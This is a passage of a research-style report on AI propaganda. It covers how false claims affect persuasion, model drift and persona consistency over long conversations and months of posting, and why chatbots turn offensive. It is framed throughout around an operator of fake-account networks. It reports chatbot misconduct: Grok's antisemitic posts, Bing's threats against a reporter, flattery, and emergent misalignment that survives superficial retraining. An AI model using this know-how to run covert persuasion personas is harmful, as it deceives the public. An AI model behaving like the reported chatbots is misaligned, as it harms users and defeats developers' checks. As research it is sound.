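Among people who began by disagreeing, the most persuasive conditions shifted opinion by 26.5 points. Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply plenty of facts and evidence, rather than to tell stories or appeal to a person's moral values, but this instruction also made them less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right under this instruction and 78% under the others.

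The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims, not the reason the models were persuasive. If false claims were more persuasive than true ones, a version of a chatbot that gets six of 20 claims wrong should shift opinion further than a version that gets two of 20 wrong. When the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims, they found no significant advantage for less accurate versions in any of their three studies. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

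These results show that false claims had no special power to persuade. Another result in the same study suggests that an operator's model also loses little persuasiveness when it makes mistakes. The researchers trained some open-weight models on persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which made the models' claims about five percentage points more accurate but hardly changed how persuasive the models were. If errors had been putting people off, the more accurate models should have been more persuasive.

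Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide more direct evidence. They had 6,923 people hold text conversations with either an AI model or a human, without telling them which. Most conversations were about ten UK policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), who chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The AI models shifted opinion by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 4.7 for members of the public.

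The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length, sent at human speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters given extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they shifted opinion. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, though it should have been the better predictor if false claims were useless or counterproductive. This is a correlation across a small number of groups, so it can't show on its own whether false claims make propaganda less effective.

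The participants' own ratings support this. After each conversation, they said whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the actual share of inaccurate claims (correlation 0.05). People also felt they had learned something from false claims as often as from true ones.

An operator who removed the errors might make the propaganda less persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3-point shift in opinion. At that rate, deleting the six or seven false claims from one of the most persuasive conversations, without replacing them, would reduce the shift by about two points. The estimate is rough because it comes from comparing different styles of argument, but it suggests that fact-checking may not be worth an operator's time in one-to-one persuasion.

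### Errors that somebody checks

A made-up fact makes propaganda less effective only if a reader already knows the truth or has a reason to check. Editors have a reason to check because publishing an invented report could damage their outlet's reputation. Professional fact-checkers look for popular claims that can be disproved. Residents of the town with the water plant can spot the wrong mayor without looking anything up.

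Some propaganda claims are easy to check because anyone can compare them with what the supposed source published. Porter, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs*, list 15 pro-Kremlin claims that fact-checkers had examined. One was that *The Guardian* had denied Russian involvement in the killings at Bucha, and another was that the Pentagon had stated there were 46 US-funded biolabs in Ukraine. Propagandists were making claims like these before chatbots were in wide use, so a false attribution is not a sign that a machine wrote the text.

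The effect of a made-up fact also depends on the format. A long article submitted to a newspaper may contain dozens of names, dates and sources, and an editor may reject it over one bad reference. A one-line comment that all politicians are liars contains nothing specific to look up. In a private conversation, the target can ask for a source, but no outsider sees the text unless the target shares it.

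Readers hold errors against a source once they find out about them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an adviser. For some people the adviser was a chatbot that always argued for the right answer, and for others it was one that always argued for the wrong answer. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, people followed the reliable chatbot 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

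So repeated errors damaged the chatbot's credibility only when somebody exposed them. People also tended to trust the chatbots from the start, and lost trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes. This would suit an operator who uses disposable accounts, because a new persona has no record of errors. Political claims are also harder to settle than physics questions, and readers seldom learn the right answer right away.

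### When readers learn that a claim was false

How much a correction hurts an operator depends on what the operator wanted people to believe. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants who had heard a chatbot argue for a theory then learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. An operator who wanted people to accept that theory would have ended up worse off.

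Few real corrections are so immediate or so thorough. According to *Would I lie to you?*, a correction usually lowers belief in a false claim, but belief generally stays higher than if the person had never seen the claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found that the effect depended on whether the message was positive or negative. Corrections reduced the influence of both by a similar amount, but negative messages had affected attitudes more to begin with, so some of their influence remained. If this holds more widely, a smear would survive correction better than false praise.

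Corrections have much less effect on broad loyalties than on belief in a specific claim. In November 2022, Porter and colleagues showed 3,946 people in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine up to three fact-checks each. Seeing a fact-check reduced belief in the false claim by an average of 0.21 points on a five-point scale. It didn't change which side people supported in the war, even when they saw several. The effect on belief also varied widely between countries, and one fact-check in Kazakhstan made people more likely to believe the claim.

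Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, found the same split during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims about crime and unemployment made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but had no measurable effect on how anyone felt about him.

Attitudes may survive a correction because the false claim's influence persists, or because the claim never influenced them. If people already supported Russia for other reasons, neither a false story about biolabs nor its correction would have changed their views. The two studies can't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show that an operator can lie freely. They also dealt with a war and a presidential candidate, on which most people had firm views. A correction might do more to change opinions about a water plant that people had only just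 heard of.

Politicians can lose support when most of what they say is shown to be false. Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018), in *Does truth matter to voters?*, showed 370 Australians real statements by one of the country's two main party leaders, followed by fact-checks. Support for the politician didn't change when people saw four false statements and four true ones, but it fell when they saw four false statements and only one true one. If readers judge news sites similarly, a front site that publishes mostly accurate news could survive a few exposed errors, while one that publishes little except inventions would lose its audience's trust. The study didn't test news sites, though, and readers may be less forgiving of an outlet they have no loyalty to.

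### From paid surveys to real campaigns

Participants in persuasion experiments agree to discuss politics and are paid for it. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, longer than most people would ordinarily spend on a stranger's political argument. Even under these conditions, the AI models' persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later.

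In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use rather than in an arranged political conversation. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or money. Other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

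The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimated that these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month.

The covert version had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, although the researchers added features to the site to steer people towards economic topics. But lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole result, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the argument. The relevant sentences typically came to 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open version. A passing remark may be too brief to change anyone's mind.

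The researchers didn't vary how accurate the chatbot was, so the experiment can't measure how much an error reduces persuasion. It does suggest that many campaigns have little persuasive effect to begin with, so an error could reduce it only slightly. The experiment also tested a company steering its own assistant, which differs from running fake accounts on social media. Someone running fake accounts can bring up the economy without waiting for a user to mention it, but readers can scroll past the post.

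In real life, people who read casually are harder to persuade, but they are probably also less likely to notice a mistake than somebody who spends 14 minutes on an argument, so the experiments may exaggerate how much errors weaken propaganda. However, the experiments leave out opposing campaigns, which have every reason to search for the Norwegian plant and publicise what they find.

Most of these studies also leave out lasting damage to a source's reputation, because participants never have to decide whether to return to it. Velez and colleagues measured some of this. People given the covertly persuasive chatbot trusted and used it as much as the control group did during the experiment, but they were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They were reacting to signs that it was trying to persuade them, which a perfectly accurate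 chatbot could also give.

People can be much harder to persuade when they know that someone is trying to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants' views shifted by about 13 points whether or not a notice told them only that they were talking to an AI. When the notice also explained the chatbot's persuasive purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points and participants came up with more counterarguments. They saw this warning before the conversation, whereas the audience of a covert campaign usually learns about it afterwards, if at all. Still, if a damaging error leads a reporter to the operator's fake accounts, readers have reason to distrust everything those accounts posted, including what was true.

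## How long can a model write or converse before it loses the thread?

The best model in a 2026 test wrote 9,000-word stories with hardly any contradictions, so topic drift is no longer much of an obstacle in posts or ordinary articles. But in conversation, even models released in 2026 make many more mistakes when a user reveals or changes the task over several messages than when they get the whole task at once. Models playing a character can also fall out of character, though reminders help.

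Early models became incoherent much sooner. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it reported that the model's text stayed coherent for a page or more, but also that it repeated itself, switched topic unnaturally and sometimes described fires burning under water. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that GPT-3 was better but still had some of these faults in longer passages. In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues put the longest text that the leading models could produce at about 1,500 words. But even GPT-2's page was far longer than a forty-word social media post, in which a model has almost no room to drift off topic.

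### Why models lose the thread

A model builds on its own earlier words, including any mistakes. It normally can't go back and delete them, and it is trained to continue text in a way that fits what came before. If it has written a wrong date, the most likely continuation is one that fits that date, and if it has written two nearly identical paragraphs, it may well write a third.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long models could carry out a very simple task without a mistake. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of the numbers. Nearly all the models got the first total right, but within 15 turns even the best had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

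The researchers then altered the record of the models' earlier answers. The more wrong totals they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the record contained no errors, so length alone reduces accuracy. Larger models were no less prone to repeating earlier errors, but models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected by them.

Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely, its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. That chance falls to one half after

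$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. This comes to 69 steps for a model that is right 99% of the time, and 693 for one that is right 99.9% of the time. In the running-total task, GPT-5 with reasoning managed more than 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

Models also handle some tasks on long texts better than others. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall held fairly steady as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a chunk of text, about three-quarters of an English word). But performance steadily declined on tasks that required tracking changes. Finding the sentence where someone puts a ring in a drawer is easier than working out where the ring is after nine people have moved it, because missing one move gives the wrong answer.

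Instructions at the start of a conversation tend to have less effect as it gets longer. A 50-word instruction makes up half of a 100-word exchange but only 1% of a 5,000-word one. A model gives weight to each earlier word when it chooses the next one. In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed that the opening instruction gets less of that weight as the conversation grows, a hypothesis that *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes and that is still unconfirmed. In Li's experiment, Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model, drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds of talking to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

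Vague requests cause drift too, because a model that lacks a detail often guesses instead of asking. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) that models gave complete answers too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and later relied on the resulting wrong answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between.

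Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a notice for a summer picnic in under 60 words. The user doesn't say where the picnic is, so the chatbot guesses a park and tells people to bring blankets. The user says it will be in the school hall, and the chatbot changes the venue but leaves in the line about blankets. The user then considers moving the start from two to three, but decides against it. Finally, the user asks for a line about parking and a warmer tone. The finished notice is 110 words long, starts the picnic at three and asks people to bring blankets to the school hall.

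The blankets were an early guess that stayed in the text, and three o'clock was a suggestion that the user rejected. The word limit was in the first message, but the model was no longer following it by the last one. Each sentence reads well, so someone who skims the notice might miss all three mistakes.

### Articles, stories and repeated edits

A model has much more room to contradict itself in a long story than in an 800-word article. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 prompts to ask models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, o4-mini, then searched each story for contradictions, such as a hospital patient named Michael Johnson on the file and Robert Wilson on the identity card. It had to quote the conflicting passages.

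| Model | Average length in words | Contradictions per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GLM-4.6 (open-weight) | 4,949 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1 (open-weight) | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

GPT-5 averaged about one contradiction per 11 stories. At the same rate per word, it would produce about one per 110 news articles of 800 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would produce about one per 24. These figures are rough, because news articles aren't stories and o4-mini may have missed some contradictions. GLM-4.6 did about as well per word as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an operator wouldn't need a closed commercial model to get fairly consistent articles. GPT-4o usually stopped after little more than a tenth of the requested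 length.

The number of contradictions in a story grew roughly in proportion to its length. The running-total experiment would suggest a steeper rise, since there each mistake made further ones more likely. *ConWriter* (2026) even found that some models made fewer errors per word in stories four times as long. This doesn't mean that long stories are easier, because the same few errors spread over more words also give a lower rate.

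Most of the contradictions concerned factual details or the order of events, and they tended to appear near the middle of a story. Models generally made more of them when they had to invent a whole story from a minimal set-up than when the prompt supplied an outline, an opening or an ending. This supports the usual remedies of planning first, keeping notes on what the text has established and checking new passages against those notes. The *ConWriter* system automates the note-keeping, checking and repair, and a paid human editor can do the same work. Operators who publish long articles under the names of invented journalists probably have little trouble with drift within a single article.

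Having a model revise the same document many times is riskier. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and a series of edits, each followed by its reverse, so a perfect model would restore the original every time. For example, a model would split an account ledger into one file for each type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of a quarter of the content, and the average across all 19 models was half.

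Each edit took place in a new session, so errors could carry over between edits only through the documents. The errors were few but serious, and a user who didn't reread everything could easily miss them. The main exception was Python programs, which 17 of the models handled almost without loss.

The researchers scored the documents strictly, which suits a ledger. Changing the butter in a recipe from 200 grams to 800, for example, lowered the score heavily. But a propaganda article could keep its slant even if a few of its figures became wrong, so the 25% probably overstates how much repeated editing would damage an operator's articles.

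### Conversations in which the task changes

The 2025 study by Laban and colleagues used tasks whose results a program could score, such as maths problems and database queries, and split each one into pieces. One problem asked how long a boy would need to make 60 snowballs if he made 20 an hour and some of them melted. In the conversational version, the user, played by a second model, first asked when the boy would be ready, then gave the numbers one message at a time.

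In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models performed on average 39% worse when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all in one message. Rewording the task to split it explains little of the drop, because models kept 95% of their original performance when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list.

Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers ran each task ten times and compared a model's good runs with its bad ones. Good runs were only 16% worse than with a single message, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100, so the same model could succeed at a task in one conversation and fail at it in the next. Splitting the task over just two messages caused this.

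Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop was 33% when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on eight models in September 2026 (*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, 2026). On average, the models got 92% of tasks right from a single message and 55% when the details arrived in pieces. The table gives both figures for three of the newer models.

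| Model | Programming | Maths | Database queries | Use of software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 95% → 77% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 95% → 65% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 95% | 98% → 56% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |

The small losses in programming may reflect developers' recent work on coding assistants. The database figures need more caution, because five of the eight models scored 42% or 43% when given the details in pieces, although they differed in strength elsewhere. Some feature of the test may be limiting the score.

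Chen and colleagues also had the simulated user propose a change and then reject it, which should have left the task unchanged. Accuracy fell by another eight points. About 60% of the new errors contained the rejected proposal, like the three o'clock start in the picnic notice. In a longer version with four of the models, four rejected proposals lowered accuracy by 21 points.

Switching to a different task is harder for models than learning a new detail. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 99% of school maths problems from a single message and 96% when some details came later. It solved 87.5% when the user had first asked for related tasks, and 80.5% when the conversation combined late details, corrections and switches. On software problems, the combination reduced its score only from 86% to 80%. Three other models fell to zero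 on the same test, apparently because they reached their limit on tool calls.

GPT-5.5 lost three points when details came late, much less than the 18 points GPT-5.6 Luna lost on problems from the same maths collection in the test by Chen and colleagues. The two tests differ in several ways, including how finely they split the problems, so neither measures how much models lose in conversation in general.

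Performance also declines in real conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested GPT-5 on questions and follow-ups from real patients, and the model's average score fell from 75 out of 100 on the first question to 59 by the second follow-up.

Restating the task recovers some of the lost accuracy. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o scored 59% when it received the pieces one by one, 77% when a final message repeated them all, and 93% when it received the original single message. Tack and colleagues restated at each turn everything the user currently wanted. After a switch of task, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% from a single message.

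Retraining can close more of the gap, at least in smaller models. Chen and colleagues trained four models to give the answers they would have given to the complete task, which raised accuracy by about 11 points. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewarded models for not answering when they lacked information, and performance rose from 63% to 75%. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) had models with 3 to 14 billion parameters learn from their own single-message answers, which brought them to 92–100% of their single-message performance. These gains support the view in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that models can do these tasks but misread what the user wants.

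When a chatbot argues with a stranger on an operator's behalf, the operator can give it complete instructions before the conversation starts, and the stranger has no authority to change them. The chatbot still has to keep track of what the stranger has said, because it would look odd if it rebutted a claim the stranger had withdrawn ten minutes earlier. But one slip does less harm in an argument than in a task with a single right answer.

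The persuasion experiments are more direct evidence. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models were more persuasive than elite debaters despite any drift that occurred. An argument that continues for days would be a harder test.

### Staying in character

A chatbot can drift from its persona even when every reply makes sense. Developers train chatbots to play a default character, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far three models' internal activity moved away from that character in conversations of up to 15 turns. The activity moved only slightly in conversations about coding or writing, but much further when the simulated user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI is self-aware.

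A character assigned by the user can also slip in the opposite direction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites research in which models gradually stopped following the user's rules and returned to their default habits. A persona written as a gruff retired miner, for example, might start to sound like a customer-service agent. The paper adds that training may make this worse, because it rewards agreeable answers. Current models still favor such answers to some degree. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which had models continue real conversations and checked their replies for flattery and other unwanted conduct, GPT-6 Astra failed 24% of the checks. The test didn't measure coherence, but a persona that flatters everyone would be bad at arguing with people.

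Some models hold their character much better than others. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one barely drifted in a test of up to 1,500 steps. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted which models would drift. Condensing the earlier conversation didn't reliably restore the default character, but adding an anchor, meant to hold the model to its role, helped in every model.

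Drift may also level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three open-weight models play customers with a goal, such as changing a flight. At each turn, they measured how far the model's word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as an example of a model that stays on task. Calling this difference *D*, they fitted a line to its change from one turn to the next:

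$$D_{\text{next}} - D = a + bD$$

If *b* is negative, drift slows as it grows and stops growing at −*a*/*b*. For example, with *a* = 6 and *b* = −0.3, a difference of 10 grows by 3 at the next turn, a difference of 20 stays the same and a difference of 30 shrinks by 3. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated stopping point was 20.4, and reminding the model of its goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered it to 17.6. This suggests that a longer conversation doesn't always mean more drift, although these conversations lasted only about ten turns, and a model can differ from GPT-4.1 without sounding out of character.

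### Keeping a persona going for months

A persona can post for months without one long conversation, because each post can be a new request that includes the same description of the character. This gives gradual drift little chance to build up. Keeping new posts consistent with old ones is harder. If the persona mentioned two sons in March and no other children, a teenage daughter in June will look suspicious. The model therefore needs the persona's history, either in full or as notes.

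The full history of a conversation can be long, but many models now accept very long inputs. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens, or roughly 6,000 to 750,000 words. Overall scores were 24% lower on average when the tests included lengths up to a million tokens than when they stopped at 128,000. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Finding particular passages was among the abilities that declined most. GPT-5.2's score for this fell from 88 to 47, although it remained almost perfect at learning from examples in the input.

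Problems can begin well before a million tokens. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy when the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, though one of the 26 models showed no loss. Most models also made up more answers about things the documents didn't contain. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3% to 12%.

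A persona that publishes ten forty-word posts a day would produce about 73,000 words in six months, or just under 100,000 tokens. A good current model could take in that whole record, though it might still miss a detail. It would have more trouble with facts that change, as *LEAPS* found, such as where the persona lives after moving from Leeds to York and back. This evidence is indirect, because none of these tests maintained a persona for months.

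A page of notes would avoid most of the difficulty by making the input short again. But a person or program has to keep the notes correct, and a mistake in them could reappear in every later post.

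## When do chatbots produce offensive text, and does it hurt or help an operator?

Chatbots usually produce offensive text because of hostile training data, a user who provokes them, a change in their instructions, or extra training with unintended effects. An operator can lose an account or part of an audience over an unexpected slur, so a slur can do more damage than a small contradiction in a persona's life story. But some operators want hostile text, and their problem is controlling it.

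### Hostile text in the training data

A model trained on a large part of the internet learns to write offensive text as well as ordinary text, and which it writes depends heavily on the text it is given. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) tested this by giving models the openings of sentences from web pages and using an automatic detector to score the continuations for toxicity. Several models wrote something toxic at least 10% of the time when the opening was toxic, but none did so more than 5% of the time when it wasn't. For YaLM, a model from the Russian company Yandex, the rate was 15.7% with toxic openings and 2.8% with the others. When the openings came from Wikipedia articles, only one model reached 1%.

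Developers add safeguards to keep offensive text out of a chatbot's replies. Meta's BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot opened to the American public in August 2022, had several. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), one part of the system proposed likely words, and a second part trained on human feedback had to agree with them. The chatbot also tried to change the subject when it detected a sensitive topic.

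Some offensive replies still got through. Fortune (2022) described a screenshot in which BlenderBot 3 appeared to say that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". Meta said that all conversational chatbots sometimes mimic or generate biased and offensive remarks. It later retrained the model on users' feedback, and ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* reports that the new version gave safer replies in difficult conversations.

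The BlenderBot demo also measured how often a chatbot produces offensive text in ordinary use, which is rarely measured. Meta first reported that users had flagged 0.16% of replies as rude or inappropriate. A few days later, after collecting 260,000 messages, it put the figure at 0.11%, or about one message in 900. Users flagged nonsensical and off-topic replies roughly ten times as often. The true rate of offensive replies was probably higher, because only a quarter of participants gave feedback and users who had tried to provoke an insult had little reason to report one.

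A rate from 2022 is weak evidence about today's chatbots, and recent tests tend to measure bias rather than the frequency of abuse in everyday conversations. In *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, Jeffay (2026) reports that Israeli researchers found popular chatbots more likely to associate Jewish people with privilege and dominance, and less likely to associate them with warmth and friendliness. The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* reports that the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, found every leading chatbot it tested worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. Both results suggest that open abuse is only part of the problem, but neither shows how often ordinary replies are offensive.

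### Users who steer the conversation

Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay became notorious for racist posts in March 2016, after a dedicated group of users exploited a weakness that let them make it repeat vile statements. Microsoft had tested Tay before the launch but admitted to a "critical oversight" in not preparing for such an attack, according to Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016). The company began fixing the weakness and said it would need to keep testing with large groups of people, sometimes in public.

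Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023, needed less prompting to produce offensive text. In one long conversation, an Associated Press reporter asked it to explain its earlier hostility. It compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

Microsoft partly blamed the length of such conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge*, it said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies that didn't fit its intended tone, and that very long sessions could confuse the model. Harmful output was partly a form of topic drift here. In a second post with the same title, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day. The limit affected few people, since most found their answer within five turns.

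In the largest public case of 2026, users openly asked for abuse. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply publicly to posts on the social network X. In early March, users began asking it for "vulgar" comments with nothing held back. Sky News' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* found racist and profane replies about Islam and Hinduism. Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 fans died, repeating an initial police accusation that was later debunked. When people complained, Grok's replies described the post as exaggerated football banter that a user had asked for.

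*Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (Carroll, 2026) reports that X executive Wifredo Fernández told British MPs that some of Grok's responses had been unacceptable and that engineers were investigating. Grok had already stopped replying to some requests for vulgar comments, which Sky News took as a possible sign that X had blocked certain wording.

### Changes to the standing instructions

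Most chatbots receive standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. A change to these instructions can affect every conversation at once. In May 2025, for example, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed a change made by a "rogue employee".

A more serious failure followed on 7 July, when an xAI update accidentally restored some old instructions. For 16 hours, until the company paused Grok's public replies, the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler and repeated conspiracy theories and antisemitic tropes (Gold, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*).

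xAI then ran experiments to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces its statement, which blames three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

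Musk said Grok behaved this way because it had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company removed the old code and published the new system prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

The old instructions may not have been the only cause. Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that a few days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. These explanations are compatible, because an instruction to match a hateful thread does the most damage in a model that has learned a lot of hateful text.

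An operator could easily make the same mistake as xAI. A persona has to sound human and fit into a community, so its instructions are likely to resemble the lines that xAI blamed. Those instructions might work as intended in a calm discussion about a new water plant, but if other users start posting hateful comments, the persona may do the same, even though its instructions contain nothing hateful.

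### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning can also make a model harmful on subjects the extra training never covered. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws, and the models then misbehaved in areas unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The effect largely disappeared when the training presented the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The code was almost identical in the two versions, so the difference must have come from the implied intention. Slipping flawed code to an unsuspecting user implies malice, which is absent when a teacher shows the code in a lesson.

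*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation. Models learn to imitate many kinds of speaker during their original training, including unpleasant ones. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to such speakers, and one, which they called a "toxic persona", affected misbehaviour especially strongly. Training on bad examples in one field seems to strengthen this persona, which then appears in other fields too. Misbehaviour also spread this way after training on incorrect data in many subjects, and in models with no safety training.

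Experiments that directly change a model's internal activity support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of activity shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These figures don't show how often a fine-tuned model would insult somebody, because misalignment includes deception and dangerous advice as well as abuse, and the rates depend strongly on the questions asked.

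The form of the training data also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmful documents written by people didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial pairs of instructions and responses based on the same content did. A model fine-tuned on a hateful forum might therefore learn to write like the forum without becoming malicious in general, while one trained to answer requests in a hateful way would be more likely to become so.

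Developers can look for the toxic persona inside a model, which sometimes reveals a problem before any bad answers appear in tests. They can also fine-tune the model again on a small amount of harmless data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that this reversed the misalignment even when the data was unrelated to good behaviour.

Later work suggests that the repair can be superficial. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which further harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared when a prompt resembled the original bad training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that the problem affects a model's answers to some questions much more than others, so a short test could miss it.

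Hidden abusive behavior is mainly a risk for operators who fine-tune their own open-weight models. A model trained on deceptive or hostile replies might behave well in a quick check and then become abusive on the subject of the campaign. Operators who only write instructions for a commercial chatbot don't risk training this behavior into it.

### What unwanted abuse costs

Even a low rate of offensive posts adds up across a network. Suppose a persona posts ten times a day and 0.16% of its posts are rude or inappropriate, the higher of the two BlenderBot figures. It would publish about three such posts in six months, and a network of 100 personas would publish about 290. This estimate is crude, because BlenderBot was chatting with people who sometimes provoked it. A current model instructed to write posts would probably produce fewer offensive ones.

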